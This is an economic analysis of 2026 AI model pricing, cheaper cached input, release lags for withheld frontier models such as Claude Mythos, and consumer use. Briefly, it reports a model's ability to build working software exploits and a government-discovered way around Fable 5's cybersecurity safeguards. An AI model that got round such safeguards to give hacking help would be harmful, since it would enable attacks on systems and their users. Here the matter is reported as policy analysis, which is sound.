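Vercel, a company that hosts web applications, runs a gateway through which developers send requests to many models. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) for June found that customers paid almost 20% more per token in May than in April. In May, DeepSeek's share of the gateway's tokens rose from under 1% to 17%, while its share of spending stayed near 1%. For the overall average to rise despite this, the average price of the other tokens must have gone up by about 40%. Some customers were moving to very cheap models while others paid more for the best ones.

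### The cuts

The table lists the main prices from April to November. Its last column gives the cost of one long coding-agent session that uses 20 million cached tokens, 200,000 fresh input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. Most of the prices come from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), which compiles a timeline from the companies' announcements.

| Date | Model | Input | Output | Cached input | Agent session |
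|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $14.00 |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $27.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $0.50 | $14.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $6.00 | $0.10 | $2.80 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $0.50 | $13.50 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.02 | $0.56 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.40 | $10.80 |
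| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $0.25 | $12.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.00 | $27.00 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.20 | $6.80 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.20 | $5.40 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.01 | $0.27 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.10 | $3.40 |
| Late November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $0.40 | $13.60 |

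The session cost $14.00 on OpenAI's Sol model in June and $3.40 at the end of September on the model two versions later. Woolf found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to Astra, which cost $27 for the same session.

In August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20% for input tokens, from $5 to $4, and by a third for output tokens, from $30 to $20, according to *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) from Amazon Web Services, which resells the model. A customer's saving therefore depended on the mix of tokens. It was 23% for the agent session and 29% with three input tokens for every output token. Woolf gives the cut as about 20%, and Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) as more than 20%. OpenAI presented the new price as a promotion that would last at least until 21 November, but a month after the cut, GPT-6 Sol came out at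 half that price.

Anthropic cut prices in other ways. It launched Claude Sonnet 5, its mid-sized model, on 30 June at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, which it made permanent in August. By 7 October it had also released Claude Haiku 5.5 to replace its small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which cost $1 and $5. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, noted that Luna had cost the same as Haiku 4.5 for input until July and a fifth as much afterwards.

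### Why the price of cached text matters most to agents

Fable 5.1 has the same input and output prices as Fable 5, so a buyer who compared only those would have seen no change. The agent session costs $27 on the older model and $12 on the newer one:

Fable 5: 20 × $1.00 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $27

Fable 5.1: 20 × $0.25 + 0.2 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $12

Agent requests are very long because agents resend so much of their history. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for a request from a person, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a report on the marketplace's own traffic. Averaged over all of OpenRouter's models, a fresh input token cost almost 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token 28 times as much.

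Woolf estimates that a 75% cut in the cached rate lowers the cost of using Fable by 70–75%. That estimate is too high for most work. In the session above, cached text is 98.5% of the tokens but only 74% of the original bill, so the cut saves 56%. In a session where output accounts for half the bill, which is typical of some coding agents, the same cut would save less than 38%.

Developers now compete on the price of cached input. Anthropic set it at 5% of the input price for Opus 5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol the same day with a cached rate of 10%, and a week later released GPT-6.1 Sol with the same input and output prices but a cached rate of 5%. That change cut $2.00 from the $5.40 cost of the agent session.

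### What OpenAI's efficiency gains can explain

OpenAI explained the Luna price cut in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, under human direction, had rewritten the low-level code that runs OpenAI's models, which helped lower serving costs by 20%. Sol had also run hundreds of experiments that made token generation over 15% more efficient. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, attributes the second gain to speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them together.

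If the two gains are separate and both apply in full to Luna, they combine like this:

remaining cost = 0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70

The two gains OpenAI put numbers on save about 30%, which would lower the price to 70% of its old level. The 80% cut lowered it to 20%, so a further reduction of 71%, or a factor of about 3.5, remains unexplained. If one simply compares 30% with 80%, the two gains explain a little over a third of the cut.

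OpenAI named other improvements, including better routing of requests to its chips, which could lower the cost of each token. But some work differently. Better management of an agent's context, for example, raised Sol's score on a set of visual puzzles from 13.3% to 38.3% with a sixth of the output tokens. Customers benefit from that even if the price per token stays the same, and it gives the company no reason to lower that price.

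OpenAI also wrote that the new prices reflected years of work on how it builds and serves its models. But it could already have included any gains made before the end of June in Luna's launch price, so only progress in the following five weeks can explain a new price for the unchanged model.

Shared engineering gains also don't explain why the cuts varied in size. On the day OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80%, it cut Terra's by 20% and left Sol's unchanged. OpenAI had measured its serving gains across the whole GPT-5.6 family and reported no improvement specific to Luna. The most likely explanation is that Luna's launch price included a large margin, which OpenAI gave up because competition was strongest there. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI doesn't publish what each model costs to run.

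Anthropic said that Opus 5.5 needs less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that the price reflects this. This explanation is easier to accept because Opus 5.5 is a different model, so a large change in its running costs is plausible.

### Six cents on the dollar

OpenAI also said Luna performed about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier, at roughly 6% of the cost per task and nearly nine times the speed. That is a 17-fold fall in cost per task in one year, a little faster than the 13-fold annual fall Epoch AI estimated in September and well above the MIT team's range of 5- to 10-fold.

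Most of the fall came from the price cut. At the launch price, which was five times higher for every kind of token, the cost of the same tasks would have fallen about 3.3-fold over the year. Someone measuring the trend on 29 July would have found prices falling slowly, but two days later would have found them falling faster than almost any estimate.

Taken literally, the claim also implies that Luna is about a year behind the frontier. Luna became ChatGPT's free model a week after the price cut, so free users would also be about a year behind, more than twice the five months suggested by the sizes of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI may have chosen year-old models because their high prices made the comparison striking, in which case Luna could be better than the claim implies.

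### DeepSeek V4 Flash as a cause

DeepSeek released V4 Flash in April at $0.14 for input, $0.28 for output and $0.0028 for cached input. The agent session costs 11 cents at those rates. It cost $2.80 on Luna at launch, 25 times as much, and 56 cents after Luna's price cut.

Woolf thinks that no company cuts a price by 80% without outside pressure, and reproduces a chart from OpenAI's own announcement that plots models by quality and cost per task. At its old price, Luna would have compared poorly on that chart with DeepSeek V4 Pro, the larger counterpart of V4 Flash. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* likewise reported that cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their costs, and noted that price cuts often come months after a launch. DeepSeek's use was growing, and by July it had passed Google to rank second by tokens handled on Vercel's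 gateway, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026).

OpenAI's price changes on 30 July fit the explanation that it was responding to cheap open models. It cut Luna's price a great deal, Terra's a little and Sol's not at all. Cheap open models are good enough for much of Luna's work, such as sorting documents or answering routine messages, but rarely for Sol's.

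V4 Flash had been on sale for two months when OpenAI announced Luna at $1, so OpenAI set that price knowing about it. In July it learned how customers responded. Terra and Luna's combined share of all tokens on OpenRouter rose from 0.7% before a period of discounts to 7.8% during it, according to *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Roughly three-quarters of the gain came from other companies' models. The rest came from OpenAI's other models, which reduced the company's revenue, since a token that moved from Sol to Luna at July's new prices brought in a twenty-fifth as much.

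There is also evidence that open and closed models compete less directly than their prices suggest. Lisk (2026), in a New York University study of weekly use on OpenRouter, found that customers who leave a model because of its price mostly move to another of the same type. Substitution within the open group or within the closed group was about 15 times stronger than substitution between them. And only 3.6% of the American businesses in one large set of spending records paid for open or Chinese models in the late summer, as Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reported. (Some others probably use them through a hosting company without appearing in that count.)

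Lisk's study predates Luna, which, unlike most closed models, did the same jobs as V4 Flash. DeepSeek was probably a main reason the price of the cheapest closed model fell so far, and a minor reason for the September price cuts to larger models. Those cuts look more like the result of competition between OpenAI and Anthropic, which released GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 on the same day.

Low prices may also reflect subsidy. PitchBook argued in July that the lowest prices were below the cost of serving the models, with private credit covering the difference. If that is right, some of the year's cuts could be reversed. Rising chip rents make this concern more reasonable. In November, rents for three common Nvidia chips rose 4% to 11% in a month, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), while the average price of a token fell 39%.

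### What businesses actually paid

Several companies publish effective prices, each for a different group of customers.

| Index | Whose spending it covers | High point | Later reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | American businesses' spending on OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.22 per million tokens, late February | 48% lower in October |
| Silicon Data | Open and closed models, from over 20 price and volume sources | $2.07, late May | 54% lower in October; $0.65, or 69% lower, on 21 November |
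| Vercel | Applications that use its gateway | May and June | 57% below April in its October edition |
| OpenRouter | Paid tokens on its marketplace | Not given | 84% lower in late November than in early January |

The October figures for Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, and Silicon Data, a market-data firm, come from *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026). Ramp's price was still falling after that. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), published on 11 November, reports a 21% drop in the month before its update.

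The indexes show that prices fell, but they differ for the spring. Ramp's index peaked before GPT-5.5 came out. 李's *AI Token支出指数跌近20%，用户边际付费意愿或现降温迹象*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Silicon Data's index almost doubled between its launch in December and its peak in May. Part of the difference is probably due to coverage, because Ramp's index tracks only two sellers and Silicon Data's tracks more than 300 models.

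Vercel's figures show most precisely when prices fell. The price per token rose almost 20% in May, stayed flat in June and fell 13.6% in July, which brought it back to about its April level. By the October edition it was 43.3% of that level, according to Woolf, so nearly all of the decline came after the Luna cut. Vercel attributed the July decline to customers changing their mix of models, which is plausible because the Luna cut came on July 30.

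Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* page lists three things that move the index: providers changing their prices, customers switching between expensive and cheap models, and changes in which models count or in the balance of input and output. The last two can lower the index without anyone cutting a price. On GPT-6 Sol, a chat message with 1,000 input tokens and a 400-token answer costs 0.6 cents, or $4.29 per million tokens. The agent session on the same model costs $5.40 for 20.3 million tokens, or 27 cents per million. A firm that moved from chat to agents would see its average price per token fall by 94% while its total bill rose.

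Agents accounted for 19% of the tokens on OpenRouter in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026. In the first full week of January 2026, tokens used by agents cost $1.00 per million, and tokens used by people cost 82 cents. By the week of 9 November, the price had fallen 88% for agents, to 12 cents, and by half for people, to 41 cents. The drop for people is the better guide to how the cost of ordinary chat changed, although people also switched models during the year.

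Open models also pulled the averages down. Their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% in early December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for almost three-quarters of spending. List prices of open models did not fall steadily. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026), which recorded every model's price once a day, counted 129 cuts and 123 increases that month. Half of the changes returned a model to a recent price. Closed models seldom change price. Only 6% did so between late August and mid-November, compared with almost half of open models, according to the same site's *OpenRouter price changes* (2026). Closed developers normally lower prices by releasing a new model, which is another reason the Luna cut stood out.

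These declines break with 2025, when Demirer and colleagues found that the average price on OpenRouter stayed about constant because customers spent their savings on better models. In 2026 many customers kept the savings. Ramp's economist, Kharazian, told Roytburg that companies began to set cheaper models as the default for their staff. In Ramp's data, the top models' share of use fell from about 53% in early August to 45% in September.

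### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because they would make steam power worth using in more places. People in the AI industry cite this "Jevons paradox" to argue that cheaper tokens will increase spending on AI. Whether spending rises depends on the elasticity of demand, e, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

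tokens used = A × price^(−e)

spending = price × tokens used = A × price^(1−e)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the models are. Token use rises as the price falls whenever e is above 0, but spending rises only if e is above 1. If e is exactly 1, spending stays the same, and if e is below 1, spending falls.

OpenRouter publishes a measure of e for its own customers, and EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) reports it for three quarters. The table shows what each value would mean if the price halved and nothing else changed.

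| Estimate of e | Source | Spending after the price halves |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | OpenRouter, April to June | 23 times higher |
| 1.6 | OpenRouter, July to September | 52% higher |
| 1.2 | OpenRouter, October to 16 November | 15% higher |
| 0.78 | Lisk, for a typical single model | 14% lower |

The top row is not a credible estimate of how use responds to price. Use grew in the spring because agents had become good enough for real work. The formula includes that growth in A, but comparing growth in tokens with changes in price attributes all of it to price. The later, lower values have the same flaw to a smaller degree, so the true elasticity is probably below them.

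Lisk's estimate comes from a statistical model of customers' choices, designed to separate the effect of price from other influences. The estimate is hard to reconcile with the Jevons argument. A single model's customers can switch to a rival, so demand for one model should respond more strongly to price than demand for all models together. If e is only 0.78 for one model, it should be lower still for the market. But the study measures reactions from week to week, so it misses demand from new products built around cheaper tokens, which firms may need months to develop.

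Two comparisons over longer periods give an e well above 1. OpenRouter's tokens grew 52-fold from early January to late November while spending grew 8.4-fold, which gives an e of about 2.2 if price explains all of the growth. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that tokens on Ramp's panel grew 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold, which gives an e of about 2.8 on the same assumption. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, still considers it unsettled whether spending will grow enough to pay for the data centers.

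Dubach (2026) is more pessimistic in *Jevons Paradox in AI*, noting that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago but that prices fall at nearly the same speed, so cheaper tokens alone don't increase revenue. This means e equals 1, which fits the autumn of 2026 well but not the year as a whole, because OpenRouter's tokens grew much faster than their price fell.

### Flat spending at Ramp, growth at Vercel

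Ramp's business customers used more tokens in August and September but spent no more than before, which Kharazian told Phillips had never happened. Vercel's customers increased their spending by 43% in May and 37% in July. Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) reports a 27% increase in June, so spending rose 2.5-fold over the three months.

The Ramp and Vercel series mostly cover different months, so they conflict less than they seem to. Spending in Ramp's series also grew fast in July, by 42%, according to SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch article. The series disagree about August and September, when Ramp's stalled and Vercel's, by Woolf's account, continued to rise.

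The customers also differ. Ramp records what firms pay OpenAI and Anthropic, and 1% of the firms account for 80% of the spending. Most firms in that 1% are technology, finance and technical-services companies whose programmers use coding agents. If a few hundred of them tell their engineers to use cheaper models, the total stops growing. Vercel's gateway, used by more than 200,000 teams, carries traffic from finished applications. Its total rises as new teams join and as the applications gain customers, even if the teams' programmers are told to spend less.

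Ramp's October figures show a small recovery. Spending rose 1.65% to a new peak while the price fell 21%, so use must have grown by about 29%. By the formula, e was 1.07. Token spending grew 2.1% at OpenAI and 0.5% at Anthropic. According to the SnipVote summary, Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing attributes about $600 million of lost revenue growth to price cuts.

Spending growth on OpenRouter slowed at about the same time. Weekly spending has lagged behind token use since early October, and in the four weeks to 16 November tokens rose by 39% while spending growth rounded to zero. Separate figures for the whole paid market, reported by EconoTimes, show tokens up 79% and spending up 8% in November, after a 40% rise in spending in October. Spending grew slowly or not at all in the autumn in three sources with different customers, so Ramp's summer result looks less like a quirk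 of its panel.

Cheaper tokens have widened the range of buyers a little. In October, engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and their spending was below its summer high. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, possibly because firms were installing chatbots to answer their customers. Kharazian expects this kind of work to run on fast, cheap models such as those whose prices fell furthest.

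## When the strongest models are held back

The price cuts of 2026 applied only to models that customers could buy. That year, developers often kept their strongest models to themselves or a few chosen partners for weeks or months before general sale. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the best case to follow because most steps from private testing to cheap competitors have known dates.

### From Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5

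In March 2026, Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing a model called Claude Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). On 7 April Anthropic announced the model but did not put it on sale. Under a program called Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software.

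The concern was hacking. According to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*, the model turned 72.4% of the software flaws it identified into working attacks, which earlier Claude models had consistently failed to do. It scored 83.1% on the CyberGym cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

By 2 June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organizations. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need safeguards that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built. On 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale and described it as a Mythos-class model.

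Anthropic could do this because it released only some of the model's capabilities. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but passes sensitive cybersecurity questions to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, through Glasswing. In September the next version, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to approved American organizations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

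The same model therefore has two release lags. For coding and office work, the lag was 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June, or 70 to 100 days counting from Fortune's report in March. Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software engineering, and Mythos Preview had scored 77.8%, so the public got at least the April level of coding ability. For hacking, the lag had reached five months by September and had not ended.

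Three days after the launch, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in response to a US government export control directive. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration, which uncovered a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. A Fable model was back on general sale by 1 September, when Anthropic launched Fable 5.1. If the suspension is included, the release lag was between 63 and 147 days.

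### Other limited releases

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but made it available only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it did this at the government's request while the two sides worked out a repeatable process for future releases. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. OpenAI put the model on general sale 13 days later.

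| Capability | First users outside the developer | General sale | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos class, with safeguards | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| Mythos class, hacking ability | 7 April 2026 | not by September | at least 147 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | over the following days | a few days |

Up to September, release lags were short for everything except hacking, and they were not growing. The table counts each lag from when the first outsiders got access, so it leaves out any earlier period of private use.

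### Which cheaper models matched Fable

How long the public waited for a cheaper equivalent depends on what counts as a match. By one broad measure, there was almost no gap to close. Fable 5, a "Mythos-class" model, scored 161 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out, only 2 points more than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, Fable 5 led by almost 22 points.

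The table lists later models that someone judged equal to or better than a Mythos-class model on some measure.

| Model and date | Basis for the match | Days since Fable 5 went on sale | Days since Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 July | OpenAI's result on ExploitBench, against Mythos Preview | 30 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | Some of Anthropic's launch benchmarks | 45 | 108 |
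| GPT-5.6 Luna at its reduced price, 30 July | OpenAI's result on Agents' Last Exam | 51 | 114 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | Woolf's judgment | 105 | 168 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, downloadable from 4 November | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 148 | 211 |

The last column is always 63 days longer, because it includes the release lag.

On 30 July, OpenAI said that Luna outperformed Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. The cost estimate is plausible. Luna's rates were 42 to 50 times lower than Fable 5's, so it would have been about 98% cheaper if both models used the same number of tokens, and 99% cheaper if it used about half as many. Without Luna's 80% price cut that day, the saving would have been at most about 95%.

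The performance claim is harder to accept as a general statement. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Luna performed about as well as the frontier models of a year earlier, but Fable 5 was only seven weeks old. Both statements can be true only if Agents' Last Exam suits Luna unusually well or Fable unusually badly. Results on another test of long tasks make a general match look unlikely. MindStudio, which sells AI-agent software, reports that on Terminal Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model in Luna's family, scored 37.3%. Fable 5.1 was newer than Fable 5, which accounts for some of that gap but probably not most of it.

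A single win also proves little when a developer can choose from dozens of benchmarks, as Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 showed.

The Sol result has a different weakness. OpenAI described Sol as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. But in OpenAI's own trials against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. Mythos Preview had been alarming because it could build complete attacks. The first downloadable model that could do so, GLM-5.3, came five months after Mythos Preview.

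Even that five-month figure is contested. foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes opinions ranging from fears of damage in the hundreds of billions to the view that small open models can do similar things with the right setup. If the second view were correct, holding Mythos Preview back would have delayed very little. The size of the jump on CyberGym and the five months GLM-5.3 took are both evidence against the strongest version of that view.

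A line of models can catch up with a stronger model on benchmarks well before it does so in use, as Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 show. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, some of its launch scores exceeded Fable 5's, but Woolf describes the feedback from real use as more mixed. Two months later, Woolf judged Opus 5.5 better than Fable 5.1, which was three weeks old. The capability lag behind Fable 5 was about six weeks by benchmarks and 15 weeks by Woolf's judgment.

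Woolf is one experienced programmer, and the judgment is mostly about coding. But if others agree, the saving is large. The long agent session that cost $27 on Fable 5 cost $6.80 on Opus 5.5, a fourfold drop in 15 weeks. OpenAI's models followed a similar pattern. Woolf calls GPT-6 Sol a "dud", but found GPT-6.1 Sol comparable to GPT-6 Astra 26 days after OpenAI announced Astra.

On 17 November, Epoch AI published results from testing six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its capabilities index. A cheap model that equals the leader on an index may still be unable to do a whole job, because the leader can't either. The results don't settle whether a cheaper model has caught up with Fable.

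### The November pause

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed several delays, each of which affects the public differently. He called a full stop to AI development infeasible and undesirable but argued for slowing down enough to manage the risks.

The most important case for buyers is that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company's misuse classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests, "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause directly lengthens the release lag, and Amodei gave no end date.

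Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. This delay was separate from the release pause, though CyberScoop treats it as part of the pause. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company wanted time to secure its models against theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. A pretraining delay makes the next capability exist later, for Anthropic and for everyone else who would have used it, but doesn't lengthen the release lag.

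As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) estimates that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if the company kept to it throughout. Lifland's forecasting model shows the six-week pretraining delay postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research carries on, though Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect.

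Amodei called six weeks substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". That closeness also limits what one company can achieve by pausing a release. If Anthropic alone holds back a capability, a competitor will probably sell something similar within months, and Anthropic's customers can switch. The public would wait much longer only if the leading companies held back together.

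In November, it became more likely that the strongest models would be held back. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, but part of their account is already visible, since an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases.

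Some insiders would let outsiders benefit without direct access, through products for science, mathematics and business that run on the internal models. The public would then see some of a frontier model's results without being able to use the model, and none of the three kinds of lag would reflect that.

### How secrecy distorts the measured gap

Because the usual estimates start the clock when a closed model goes on sale, they leave out the release lag:

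delay since the capability existed = release lag + measured capability lag

Kimi K3.1 Pro became downloadable 148 days after Fable 5 went on sale, but 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview scored about as well as Fable 5 on the same index, the usual method missed 30% of the delay.

A long pause would make the measured lag misleading in a second way. Suppose the leading companies release nothing stronger than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra for a year, and during that time an open model matches and then passes both. The usual method would put the lag at zero, and journalists would report that open models had caught up, even if the leading companies' internal models had moved further ahead. A shrinking measured gap is good evidence of catching up only while the leading companies are selling their best models.

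Holding back the strongest models could also slow the developers who follow. Anthropic argues that Chinese developers lack computing power and have stayed close partly by collecting American models' answers on a large scale and training on them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but such training, known as distillation, is an ordinary technique, and a developer can't distill a model it can't query. If distillation explains much of how quickly open models follow, withholding a model for a long time would delay them too.

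### Mythos-class models by 2029

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By early December, the forecast was partly right. OpenAI's Astra had scored 57.9% on Terminal Bench 4.0, passing Fable 5.1. Moonshot and Amazon had released downloadable models that reached at least Fable 5's level on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. Each of these comparisons covers only one measure, and four companies may not be "many", but the forecast period had six months left.

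It takes longer for such models to become cheap enough for everyone. One way to estimate the date is to ask when the agent session that cost $27 on Fable 5 in June 2026 will cost 27 cents, as it does on GPT-6 Luna, the model ChatGPT gives to free users. That is a hundredfold fall, and the waiting-time formula gives these dates:

| Fall in cost per year | Where the rate comes from | Date the session reaches 27 cents |
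|---|---|---|
| 2.3 times | Zhu, for stronger models | late 2031 |
| 5 times | Bottom of the MIT team's range | April 2029 |
| 10 times | Top of the MIT team's range | June 2028 |
| 13 times | Epoch AI, September 2026 | March 2028 |
| 40 times | GPT-4's science score, 2023 to 2024 | September 2027 |

Fable 5's abilities would be that cheap by the start of 2029 only if the cost falls at least sixfold a year. If Woolf is right about Opus 5.5, the cost has already fallen fourfold, and a further fall of about fourfold a year would be enough. Most of the estimates meet that requirement, but Zhu's doesn't, so 2029 is a reasonable guess with a real chance of being years too early. Even cheap models can come with usage limits. OpenAI still limits free users' access to agents, which is where a Mythos-class model would be most useful.

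Home computers might reach Fable 5's benchmark scores sooner. If models that fit on one gaming card stay up to a year behind the frontier, they would match those scores by about mid-2027, though they may still fail at long agent tasks.

All of these dates assume that developers keep releasing strong models, and governments may not let them. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considers three scenarios for a Chinese model as strong as Mythos. The developer might publish the weights as usual, release the model in stages with limited access for consumers, or keep it inside laboratories and ministries. In July, after Kimi K3 came out, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* discussed whether Beijing had any way to catch such a model before its developer published the weights. Since then, Z.ai has published GLM-5.3 and Moonshot has published Kimi K3.1 Pro, so events so far match the first scenario. Under either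 of the other two, the cheapest way to get a Mythos-class model would disappear, and its price would depend on the few companies still willing to sell one.

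## Does access bring economic effects?

ChatGPT's free users have had a model at least as good as GPT-4 since May 2024, long enough to look for economic effects. By late 2026, researchers could measure very heavy consumer use, a sizeable benefit to those consumers, productivity gains at a minority of firms, and reduced hiring of young people for jobs that AI can partly do. Free access probably accounts for much of the consumer use and benefit. It explains the productivity gains and reduced hiring less well, because employers could already afford GPT-4 at its launch price.

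Before a capability affects economic statistics, people have to get access to it, use it for tasks that matter, and change how they or their employers work. Those changes then have to be large enough to show up in figures for output, pay or jobs. Lower prices mostly speed up access.

### From access to use

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that 700 million people, about a tenth of the world's adults, were using the app each week in July 2025. Most of these researchers worked at OpenAI and had access to its records. OpenAI reported that its models reached more than a billion active users and two million businesses by July 2026.

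The 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or just under four each per day. The figures pool the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so they don't separate free from paid use. But only about 5% of users pay, so free users almost certainly send most of the messages. Even if the average subscriber wrote ten times as often as the average free user, free users would still send about two-thirds of them.

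The researchers had AI models classify about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations by purpose, without any human reading them. Most were not about work.

| Messages per day, consumer plans | June 2024 | June 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 213 million (47%) | 716 million (27%) | 3.4 times |
| Not work | 238 million (53%) | 1,911 million (73%) | 8 times |

The share of work messages fell mainly because existing users sent more non-work messages, and to a lesser extent because new users had different habits. Writing made up 40% of work messages, more than any other use. In about two-thirds of all writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text they supplied. Programming made up only 4.2% of all messages.

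A model of GPT-4's quality can handle most of these requests, so a cheaper frontier model would not change them much. But OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in July 2026 that six months after signing up, people send about 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for about twice as many kinds of work. That comparison may leave out people who stopped using ChatGPT, which would overstate how much a typical new user's habits change.

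### Reasoning models that few people switched on

Use can lag access by months, as it did with reasoning models. Free ChatGPT users could choose one from January 2025, but in August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that under 1% of them had used one on a given day before GPT-5 came out. Within days of the launch, the share was 7%. Among Plus subscribers, who were paying for reasoning models, it rose from 7% to 24%.

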